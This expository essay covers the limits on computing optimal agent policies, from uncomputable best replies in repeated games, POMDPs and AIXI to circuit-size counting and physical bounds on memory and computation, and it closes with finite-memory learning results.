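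Suppes also reports that if the players repeat the game and player II always uses the same computable policy, player I can find a way to win every later game. Player I keeps trying new openings, recording the sums and generating more of the list, until one of the sums appears on it at some place k. Player I then repeats the opening that gave that sum and names k each time.

A device that answered halting questions would be enough for player II, because "does i + j ever appear on the list?" is a halting question. Blass (1972) found that games that go on forever can require much more, even when their rules are computable. A winning strategy always exists in a certain hierarchy of uncomputable functions, but no level of that hierarchy is high enough for every game.

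### Opponents that punish every program

Rabin's game allows infinitely many moves, but two moves are enough if a game repeats forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In Fortnow and Whang's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Zame and Nachbar, 1996) proves that in a large class of repeated games with discounting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. A Turing machine therefore cannot always play a best reply to another Turing machine. A finite-state machine can always play a best reply to another finite-state machine, although finding that reply may take a more powerful machine.

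A simplified version shows how this can happen. In round n, the opponent treats the player's move as a guess about whether the nth program, given its own number as input, will output 0 or something else. The opponent runs the programs in the background and defects for a while whenever one stops and shows that a guess was wrong. A player who guesses correctly about every program that stops is never punished, but no program can do this. If one could, we could use it to build a new program that, given n, outputs 1 if the guess about the nth program is "0" and outputs 0 if the guess is "something else". The guess about the new program would then be wrong, because when given its own number it outputs the opposite of what was guessed.

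The question has to have two possible answers that the opponent can check. If the opponent asked only whether a program halts, the player could always answer yes and never be proved wrong, because running a program for a finite time cannot show that it will never stop.

With discounting, a near-best reply is computable. Punishment that arrives a million rounds from now barely reduces the player's total payoff, so the player can simulate the opponent far enough ahead to cover the rounds that noticeably affect that total and ignore the rest.

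When the payoff is the long-run average instead, later rounds always matter, and a near-best reply may not be computable either. Fortnow and Whang construct an opponent for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against which the best reply averages 4 and no computable reply averages more than 2.5. The opponent plays in phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones combined, and certain rounds serve as tests of particular programs. There is a phase for every combination of a program, one of its test rounds and a number of steps. The opponent defects for that whole phase if the program would have stopped after exactly that many steps and chosen the move the player made in the test round.

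A player who follows a program makes that program's move in every test round, and the opponent punishes each of these moves in some later phase. By the end of such a phase, the player has averaged at most 4 over the first half of the game and 1 over the second half, so at most 2.5 overall. This happens infinitely often. The best reply resembles the policy D, which does the opposite of every program on a list. In each test round it makes a move that the tested program would not make, and in all other rounds it defects. The opponent never punishes it, and test rounds are so rare that its average approaches 4. The opponent runs quickly because it only has to check a limited number of steps.

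Opponents like this one exist in most repeated games. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies exactly which games have such opponents when the payoff is the long-run average. The only exceptions are games in which a player's best answer to any move earns the same amount. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for instance, a player who knows the opponent's next move can always win, so the opponent cannot reward or punish the player. A computable best reply is then to simulate the opponent and beat its next move.

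Sometimes the player doesn't need to know the opponent's program. Fortnow and Whang show that in Matching Pennies one program plays a best reply to every deterministic opponent that runs in polynomial time, meaning the opponent's time per move grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. The program plays to beat the first entry on a list of all such opponents, and moves to the next entry each time it loses a round. Eventually it reaches an entry that correctly predicts all of the actual opponent's remaining moves, and the earlier losses don't affect the long-run average.

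### Planning without seeing the state

A hidden state can cause similar difficulties without any opponent. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting under uncertainty, has finitely many states, actions and observations, and fixed probabilities for what each action does in each state. The agent knows these probabilities but can't see the current state. The robot in the corridor is an example, with the charger's position as the hidden state.

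Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP with no time limit has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for total reward (with or without discounting), average reward and the chance of avoiding bad states.

Proofs of this kind use a blind agent, which gets no observations and can only choose a sequence of actions. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, describes a single system with only seven states. No program can determine, from this system's starting probabilities, whether some sequence of actions gives more than a one in seven chance of ending in a particular state.

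Rote's proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle played with tiles that each have one word on top and another below. The solver has to line up tiles, using each as often as needed, so that both rows spell the same string. For example, placing the tile a/ab before the tile ba/a spells "aba" in both rows. No program can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. In Rote's system, each action adds a tile, and the probabilities of the hidden states encode the two rows as decimal fractions. The chance of ending in the right state exceeds one in seven only when the rows match.

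The excess gets extremely small as the rows get longer, so this proof does not rule out a good approximation, but an older construction does. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), no algorithm can always tell whether the highest achievable chance of ever reaching a target is above two thirds or below one third, even when one of these must be true.

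Every POMDP with this kind of goal still has a computable near-best policy, in the form of a finite lookup table. If a policy has a 70% chance of ever reaching the target, it has at least a 69% chance of reaching it within some finite number of steps, and a table can cover those steps. But no program can find such a table for every POMDP. If one could, simple arithmetic would then give the table's chance of success, and so the approximation that no algorithm can always provide. In Rabin's game, by contrast, the policy itself has no program, even though the rules are fixed and known.

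The difficulty depends heavily on the goal and on what is hidden:

- If the agent can see the state, an algorithm can find the highest chance of reaching a target in polynomial time.
- If rewards are discounted, an algorithm can approximate the highest value of any POMDP as closely as desired, though perhaps slowly.
- If the goal is to avoid bad states forever, an algorithm can approximate the highest chance of success, even though Madani and colleagues proved that comparing it exactly with a threshold is undecidable.

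Fijalkow and colleagues add a class of POMDPs in which an algorithm can also approximate the chance of reaching a target. In these, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so once an agent learns the state, it never loses track of it. The corridor belongs to this class because the charger doesn't move. Another example is a textbook problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen as often as it likes before opening one.

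### How far AIXI is from a program

For POMDPs outside this class, a program can go through all finite tables, work out each one's chance of reaching the target and keep the best so far. Its answers approach the highest achievable chance, but there is no general way to tell when they are close enough. A function is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of answers that approaches the right one. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can answer "runs forever" at first and change its answer if the program being tested stops. The answer is eventually right, but that is little help to a machine that has to press a green or red button now.

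AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs every possible program for its environment. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used a scale of this kind to measure how uncomputable it is. Level 1 is computable, and level 2 is limit computable. Level 3 is limit computable with an oracle for the halting problem, and level 4 requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have that oracle. The table gives an upper bound on each agent's level.

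| Agent | Best policy | Near-best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, with its lifespan given as an input | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an endless life, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an endless life, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

Accepting a near-best policy lowers the level by one in every row, because it removes the problem of ties. Suppose an agent computes the values of two actions to more and more decimal places, and the digits always match. If the values are exactly equal, either action will do, but the agent can never confirm this by computing more digits. If a small loss is acceptable, the agent can stop after enough digits and take whichever action looks better.

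The first row is the most useful for real machines. A near-best policy is computable if the environment is computable, the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and rewards are bounded and discounted at a computable rate, because a program can then ignore the distant future and calculate the rest. The same reasoning works for any continuous utility function that a program can approximate to any accuracy from a long enough stretch of history. Rabin's game doesn't meet these conditions because it has infinitely many possible moves. The goal of pressing the correct button for every program doesn't meet them either, because no program can score its histories.

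AIXI is at a higher level because no program can calculate the weights it gives to possible environments. To show that AIXI has no program, Leike and Hutter assume it has one and construct an environment that runs it. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. Since the environment is computable, AIXI gives it some weight w above zero from the start. While AIXI follows its own policy, it gets no reward, so the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below w, but doing something else would be worth at least w. AIXI's policy is therefore not the best one by its own standard, which contradicts its definition.

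This argument doesn't apply to near-best policies if w is smaller than the margin. But Leike and Hutter also show that the universal machine in AIXI's definition can be chosen so that every policy within 1/9 of the best is uncomputable. With this choice, AIXI gives a lot of weight to a world in which a signal stands for some program. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and the other gives 1 at every step if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing wrongly lowers a policy's value by at least 1/8, so a policy within 1/9 of the best would have to solve the halting problem.

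The two definitions of AIXI with an endless life differ in how they treat programs that stop producing observations. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the world goes on forever without further rewards. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the action that gives 0.01. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so AIXI chooses the action that gives 1, and its near-best policies become limit computable.

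Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal for intelligent agents should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical research. This is a reasonable but low minimum, since an agent that has to act by a deadline also needs to know how good its current answer is.

For goals other than reward, Wyeth and Hutter had to decide how to value a history if a program in AIXI's mixture stops predicting partway through. They could treat this as the agent's death and score the history up to that point, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst.

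Treating the end of the predictions as death rather than ignorance can change which policy is best. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that could follow is a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking the risky action is worth 4/3 and is the better policy.

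Treating stopped predictions as ignorance also makes the value easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, a program can also approximate the highest achievable value from below. This result is stronger than Leike and Hutter's argument requires for a limit-computable near-best policy, so replacing rewards with such a utility function doesn't make AIXI any less computable.

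### Goals that refer to the agent

An agent can also have a goal that refers to its own program. Suppose a program prints only sentences it has proved from a fixed list of true axioms, which include enough arithmetic to describe programs. Following Gödel, we can write a sentence that is true exactly if this program never prints it. Printing the sentence would make it false, but the program prints only true sentences, so it never prints this one, and the sentence is true. A different program with stronger axioms can prove it. If we add the sentence to the first program's axioms, we get a new program with its own Gödel sentence.

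The goal "prove your own Gödel sentence" is therefore impossible for any program of this kind, although each of these sentences is provable by some other program. The best policy is still computable because, as with a contradictory goal, all such programs score 0 and tie for best. But the goal isn't a utility function in the usual sense, because whether a printed proof counts depends on which program printed it, not just on the history.

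An environment can refer to the agent's program too. For example, a box could run a copy of the program to predict the agent's next move, and give a reward of 1 if the prediction is wrong. A deterministic program always gets 0. A program that flips a fair coin gets 0.5 on average, which is the best possible, as long as the box has no access to the coin flips. Choosing at random could never beat the best deterministic policy in the corridor, but it does here because changing the policy also changes the environment.

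When the environment contains a copy of the agent, even the meaning of "best policy" is open to dispute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. If we hold the copy's move fixed and vary only the agent's, defecting is always better. If we take into account that both programs will make the same move, cooperating is better, because it gives 3 and defecting gives 1. Once we choose one of these standards, the best policy is trivial to compute.

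Computability becomes a problem again when agents have to predict one another. If two agents each simulate the other in full, neither simulation finishes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program might query the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 50%, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Always answering "yes" would then be wrong, and so would always answering "no". The oracle instead answers at random, with "yes" half the time. This makes the program's chance of outputting 1 exactly 50%, and the oracle may give either answer when the chance equals the number in the question.

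*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. It also describes agents that use one to learn about each other, and proves that they end up playing near-best replies in any computable environment they share. But the class of policies these agents consider is only limit computable, so settling for near-best replies doesn't give them an ordinary program. At any moment, they may be acting on an answer that more computation would change.

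## How much hardware a policy needs and how much physics allows

In every example of a best policy that no program can compute, something is unlimited: how long the agent acts, how large a number it may name (as in Rabin's game), or how many programs may appear on its screen. A real machine eventually wears out, and its sensors can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so it faces only finitely many possible histories. A lookup table, which is a program, can therefore hold any deterministic policy for that machine. If the policy involves chance, each row instead holds the probabilities of the possible actions, to as many digits as the goal requires.

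That includes the agent with the green and red buttons, as long as its screen can show only finitely many programs. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, note that some undecidable problems have small circuits for every input length. Suppose the only question of length n is whether the nth program halts. For each n, either a device that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct. The undecidability of the halting problem rules out only a program that picks the correct device for every n.

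For a machine with a limited life, then, the trouble is the size of the program.

### How far ahead a table has to look

A machine that makes one decision a second for ten years makes about 315 million decisions. If its goal discounts later rewards, a table can stop long before that. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one received now. The agent can collect at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in total. After the first H steps, the remaining rewards add at most

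γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

A policy that maximizes expected discounted reward over the first H steps and ignores everything after them is within ε = γᴴ/(1 − γ) of the best possible. No other policy can have a higher expected reward during those steps, and any advantage another policy has afterwards is worth at most ε, even if the first policy receives no further reward.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. The loss falls below 1 at H = 459, since 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.992. So a table for the first 459 actions is enough to come within 1% of the highest possible total. But suppose the agent sees one of ten things after each action. Before its 459th action it has made 458 observations, which could have gone in 10⁴⁵⁸ different ways, and the shorter histories bring the table to about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵⁸ rows. (This counts only histories that the policy's own actions could produce.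 With two possible actions, a table that also covered all the others would have about 10⁵⁹⁶ rows.)

Halving the permitted loss takes another 69 steps, which multiplies the number of rows by 10⁶⁹. A less patient agent, with γ = 0.9, needs only 44 steps to bring the loss below 1% of the highest possible total, but its table still has about 10⁴³ rows.

### Counting circuits

A table is a crude way to store a policy, but for most policies even a cleverly designed circuit can't use much less material. Claude Shannon showed this for networks of switches in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), and his argument also works for circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates.

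Suppose a robot's camera takes black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, and the robot rolls left or right depending on the image. Each image is a string of 400 bits, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current image is a function from 400 bits to one bit.

Shannon's idea was to compare the number of functions with the number of circuits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and a function can give either answer for each of them, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. That makes 16 functions of two bits and about 4.3 billion functions of five bits. To describe a circuit with S gates, we state for each gate which of the three operations it performs and where its two inputs come from. Each input may come from another gate, from one of the n input bits, or from a constant 0 or 1. This gives at most 3(S + n + 2)² choices per gate. We then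 allow for the choice of output gate and divide by the number of ways to renumber the gates, because renumbering them doesn't change what the circuit does. Beame and Sabharwal show that the result is less than (6e²S)^(S+1), provided S is at least n + 2. For these circuits to cover even half of all functions, we need roughly

(S + 1)(5.5 + log₂ S) ≥ 2ⁿ − 1

For large n, a circuit that computes an arbitrary function from n input bits to one output bit needs about S = 2ⁿ/n gates, because specifying the function takes 2ⁿ bits and the wiring of one gate carries only about n bits of information.

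For the robot's camera, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹¹⁷ gates. Some functions need far fewer, but circuits with even 1% fewer gates can compute less than one in every 2^(10¹¹⁸) functions.

The mathematician Oleg Lupanov found a construction that nearly matches this limit, which Jukna (2012), in *Our Adversary*, explains in full. For the camera it works roughly as follows:

1. Arrange the 2⁴⁰⁰ answers in a grid, with a row for each setting of the first 383 pixels and a column for each setting of the other 17. There are 131,072 columns.
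2. Cut every row into 360 strips of at most 365 answers each.
3. For each of the 360 positions, build a circuit for every pattern of answers that a strip could contain. There are at most 2³⁶⁵ patterns, so this is cheap compared with the 2³⁸³ rows.
4. For each row, join the 360 ready-made strips it needs.
5. Use the first 383 pixels to select the right row.

Step 4 needs about 360 × 2³⁸³ gates, which is most of the total. The total is about 7.1 × 10¹¹⁷, only about 10% above the minimum for a typical function. The circuit needs fewer gates than a plain table because it reuses strips. Real chips also need room for wires. Kramer and van Leeuwen proved in *The VLSI Complexity of Boolean Functions* (1984) that a chip with area of order 2ⁿ is enough for any function.

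A computer can reuse its gates, so it might need far fewer than 10¹¹⁷ of them, but it can't save memory this way. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible starting contents, program included, and each produces at most one policy, so the computer can run at most 2ᴹ of the robot's 2^(2⁴⁰⁰) policies. If M is ten bits less than 2⁴⁰⁰, it can run fewer than one in a thousand of them. A typical policy for the camera therefore needs about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, bits of memory, whatever processor runs it. A quantum computer has the same problem if its programmer has to write down the instructions, because there are too few short sets of instructions for so many policies.

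Accepting a near-best policy barely changes this. Suppose all images are equally likely and the robot's score is the share of images on which it matches a given function. One program now serves every function it nearly matches. Counting those functions shows that allowing errors on 1% of images saves at most about 8% of the memory for a typical function. A robot that gets 60% of images right, where coin tosses would get 50%, still needs more than 7 × 10¹¹⁸ bits.

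### How much fits in a kilogram

An object with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, which is proportional to its maximum entropy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used this to calculate the maximum memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Its entropy is highest when all its mass has been converted to radiation, at about 590 million degrees, and it can then store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd compared this state to a thermonuclear explosion. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus would hold about 10²⁵ bits.

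In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same method to the observable universe. Its matter can store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ in total if gravity can store information too.

This larger figure comes from the *Bekenstein bound*, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed around 1980. It limits the entropy of an object of radius R and energy E to 2πRE, in units where Planck's reduced constant, Boltzmann's constant and the speed of light equal 1. Bekenstein reasoned from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view, so the hole must grow enough to compensate. For a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre, the bound allows about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate. Only black holes reach the limit, and they hold roughly one bit for each *Planck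 area*, a square about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side. Applying this rule to the boundary of the observable universe gives Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ bits, or about 10¹²² in a more recent calculation in *The Observer World* (2026).

| Memory | Bits |
|---|---|
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10²⁵ |
| One kilogram in one litre, turned into radiation | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Table for 44 actions, with ten possible observations per step | 10⁴³ |
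| All matter in the observable universe | 10⁹⁰ |
| The observable universe, counting gravity | 10¹²⁰ to 10¹²² |
| Typical policy for a 20-by-20 image | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| Typical policy for a 21-by-21 image | 5.7 × 10¹³² |
| Table for 459 actions, with ten possible observations per step | 10⁴⁵⁸ |

A typical policy for 20-by-20 images is far too big to store in all the matter in the observable universe. If gravity could also store information, the policy would fit under some estimates of the total capacity but not others, while a typical policy for 21-by-21 images would exceed all of them.

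Physicists are still working out what the Bekenstein bound means. According to *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026), it does not hold in complete generality, but it does under reasonable further assumptions, such as that the system is not too far from spherical. In quantum field theory, the ordinary entropy of a region is also infinite. The rigorous version of the bound, which Roberto Longo has proved and *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) describes, therefore limits a finite quantity instead, which measures how far a state differs from empty space. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2025), Hayden and Wang asked whether the bound also limits how much information a receiver can get through a noisy channel. They found that it does for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but in general not for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether two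 states match. Since a lookup table consists of ordinary bits, none of this work shows how to fit a larger one into the same space.

### How many steps physics allows

Filling in the table also takes computation, as does running a cleverer program in its place. Lloyd's limit on speed comes from the Margolus-Levitin theorem, by which a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If each logical operation involves such a change, a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. For one kilogram, with E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Adding more gates doesn't help, because each gate then gets less energy and works more slowly.

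Nobody could run a computer at that speed. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in energy and give off heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. He estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform roughly 10⁴⁰ operations per second, and that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

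Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a gap in the argument about speed. He described a quantum system that applies any number of gates while passing through only about three distinguishable states. It does this by spreading the computation over many steps at once. The ratio of speed to energy grows without limit as the computation gets longer. However, the design uses about one quantum bit per step to track its progress, so long computations need a lot of space. Jordan concluded that energy alone doesn't limit speed, but that it may do so in combination with limits on how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals can travel. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, a 2025 paper, still uses the energy limit. The figures for memory seem more secure than those for speed.

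Recent estimates also differ because they count different things. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, repeat the figure of 10¹²⁰ operations, while Katz and Kotler (2026), in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, get 2⁸⁰⁶, or about 10²⁴². Katz and Kotler imagine a universe packed with classical computing elements, one Planck length apart, each performing one operation every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). They ask how large a quantum computer must be before no such hidden classical machinery could explain its results. Their number is larger than Lloyd's because they count classical operations and he counted quantum ones. Even 2⁸⁰⁶ operations are too few to implement a typical policy on black-and-white images of 29 by 29 pixels, because there are 2⁸⁴¹ such images and the policy needs an answer written down for each.

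The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter and energy are moving permanently out of reach. *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) concludes that any computer's future capacity is finite too, and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past. Today's computers are far below these limits. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the world's digital computers together perform between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations per second.

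### The price of forgetting

Real computers reach limits on energy and heat much sooner. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The laws of physics always take different states to different states, but erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The difference between the two cases therefore has to survive somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

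Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and modern computers use about a billion times more, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025). *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof* (Simas, 2026) reports that experiments have confirmed this minimum to within 10%. At the minimum, one kilowatt-hour is enough to erase about 10²⁷ bits. If each of the 6.5 × 10¹¹⁷ gates in the robot's circuit erased one bit per decision, a single decision would take about 2 × 10⁹⁷ joules. Converting all the matter in the observable universe into energy would supply only about 10⁶⁸ joules, based on Lloyd's figures for its density and size.

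But this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because you can tell its input from its output. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps, so in principle calculation itself requires no minimum amount of energy. An agent with limited memory still has to use some. Once its memory is full, it must overwrite something to store a new observation, unless it can compress what it already holds.

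### Why useful policies are small

The counting argument is about typical policies, which are as patternless as a long series of coin tosses, but useful policies usually follow rules. Suppose the robot should roll left if the number of black pixels is odd. Jukna shows that any list of cases for this rule, however they are grouped, needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, or about 10¹²⁰ for the camera, because changing a single pixel always changes the answer and so no entry can cover more than one image. Yet a circuit that combines the pixels one at a time needs only about 1,600 gates. A machine that reads the pixels in order can also follow the rule with a single bit of memory, which it flips at each black pixel.

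In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque made the same point about addition. He was answering John Searle, the philosopher who imagined a man in a room following a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Levesque replaced the Chinese questions with lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to add up. A book listing the answers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, one for each possible list, which is too many to print. Instructions for adding column by column fit on a page or two. They need only a 100-entry table for the sums of two digits, and fewer than 500 look-ups per problem. But Levesque argued that a person who memorised these instructions would have learned to add.

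Other books fall in between. A book could list the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries, and a reader could build longer sums from those. This takes fewer steps than adding digit by digit but far more storage. The extra storage isn't worthwhile for addition, because adding digit by digit is already fast.

Another way to save space is to ignore histories that will never occur. Jukna reports that if only N inputs matter, a circuit needs only about N/log₂ N gates, plus a small number that depends on the length of the input. A camera that takes one image per second takes about a billion in 32 years, so about 33 million gates would be enough to answer all of them correctly. But the robot's builder would have to know beforehand which billion images the camera will take. Otherwise the policy needs a rule that also works for new images.

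### A conversation in a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine with a huge lookup table that stores a sensible reply to every sequence of messages a person could type in an hour-long conversation. The machine would pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. But Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence behind its replies would all belong to the programmers who chose them.

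The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2014 that no such machine could exist. Shannon had estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per character, because each letter is partly predictable from those before it. The judge's first 400 characters, or about 70 words, could therefore form about 2⁴⁰⁰ different messages, and the table needs a reply for each. In an hour a judge might type 10,000 characters, which would require around 10³⁰⁰⁰ rows. Shieber also pointed out that the machine must fetch its reply before the judge gives up waiting. Since no signal travels faster than light, entries too far away to reach in time are useless, which further limits how long a conversation the table could handle.

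Block could accept all this. He was asking what we mean by "intelligent", and for that it may be enough that the machine is conceivable. Shieber's reply is decisive for the question of what hardware can do. Any machine that passes a test of realistic length must work out its replies from something much smaller than a table of conversations, as current language models do. They can keep up conversations of many thousands of words, and Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the text used to train them amounts to only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits.

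### Short goals and slow programs

People rarely want a policy that is too large to store, because a goal and environment with a short description generally have a best policy with a short description. Suppose an agent has a fixed lifespan, and a short program can simulate its environment and score its histories. We can add a planner that calculates the expected utility of every possible lookup table and keeps the best one. The combined program is still short, and it computes a best policy. Facts about the world, such as a street map, lengthen the program only by the number of bits needed to record them.

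McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some goal and environment. But if the policy has no short program, no such goal and environment can be described briefly. For a typical policy, the description must be about as long as the policy's own table.

The planner is far too slow to use, though. To plan 44 actions, with two options for each and ten possible observations per step, it has to try about 2 to the power of 10⁴³ tables. Better planners exist for many goals, but some policies with a short program have no fast one. For example, we can list all the functions from 22-by-22 images to one bit in a fixed order and pick the first that needs more than 10¹⁴² gates. Shannon's argument guarantees that such a function exists, and a short program can find it by checking every smaller circuit. But Beame and Sabharwal note that a program that runs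 for T steps can be turned into a circuit with about T log T gates, so any short program for this function must take more than 10¹²⁰ steps on some images. The policy "roll left when this function gives 1" therefore fits in a few lines of code, but by Lloyd's count the whole universe could not yet have performed enough operations to apply it to every image.

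## What a machine with fixed memory can and cannot do

A policy doesn't need a long table if a finite-state machine can run it while remembering only a little of the past. The machine's memory state determines its action, and that state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next memory state. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, call such a policy a finite-memory strategy. The machine acts the same way after all histories that lead to the same memory state, so it can't carry out a policy that requires it to tell those histories apart.

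### Counting brackets

Suppose a machine reads a row of brackets one at a time and must light a green lamp whenever every bracket so far has a partner. If it has m memory states, then at least two of the m + 1 possible openings, from 0 to m opening brackets, leave it in the same state. Suppose 3 and 7 opening brackets do. After three closing brackets, the lamp should be on in the first case and off in the second, but the machine does the same thing in both. A machine with fixed memory therefore cannot match brackets at every depth of nesting. The same limit applies to a robot that has to close as many gates as it has opened.

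The machine fails only when the nesting is too deep for its memory. A 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and nobody will ever write that many nested brackets. Memory runs out much sooner if there are both round and square brackets, because the machine has to remember the order in which to close them. At depth d there are 2ᵈ possible orders, and the memory must also distinguish between depths, so 64 bits are enough for only 63 levels.

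### Telling two coins apart

A machine watches someone toss a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Both kinds of coin are equally likely, and after every toss the machine guesses which kind it is. With unlimited memory, it can count heads and tails and go with the majority. After 101 tosses it is wrong only about 2% of the time, and the error keeps falling toward zero with more tosses. A machine with two memory states can remember which side came up last, but a guess based on that is wrong 40% of the time, however long the machine watches.

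No other machine with two states does better. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, proved that for a machine with m states, the long-run probability of error cannot fall below

P* = (2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1) / (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

Here π₀ and π₁ are the starting probabilities of the two possibilities, and γ measures how informative a single observation can be. Heads is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 times as likely. Dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives γ = 2.25. Since π₀ and π₁ are both one half and the square root of 2.25 is 1.5, the formula simplifies to

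P* = 1 / (1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹)

This is 40% for two states, about 23% for four and about 5.5% for eight.

The limit exists because a machine that can correct a wrong guess can also abandon a right one. We can order the memory states by the ratio of the time the machine spends in each with the first coin to the time it spends there with the second. Wherever we divide this ordered list in two, the machine must cross the division equally often in both directions in the long run. Either result of a toss is at most 1.5 times as likely with one coin as with the other, so the ratio can rise by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 from one state to the next, and by at most 2.25ᵐ⁻¹ from the first state to the last. For a machine that is equally reliable with both coins, the total rise is at least the square of its odds of being right, so those odds are at most 1.5ᵐ⁻¹ to 1.

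An obvious design for eight states is to put them in a row, move one place right after heads and one place left after tails, and guess the 60% coin whenever the machine is in the right half. This machine is wrong about 16.5% of the time, because a short run of misleading tosses is enough to change its guess. It does better if a toss that would move it away from either end does so with a probability of only 1 in 100. It then spends most of its time at the correct end, and its error falls to about 5.8%. Lowering that probability further brings the error closer to 5.5%, but at zero the machine would stay forever at whichever end it reached first. So no eight-state machine is the best possible, although some come very close to the 5.5% limit.

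Choosing at random could not improve on the best policy for the robot in the corridor, but it can help when memory is fixed, because the machine can use chance to decide when to update its memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states m, there are problems in which every deterministic machine with m states does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state machine with random updates is almost always right. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, found that for any one problem, a deterministic machine can match a randomized one by using a fixed number of extra bits, however much memory the randomized machine has.

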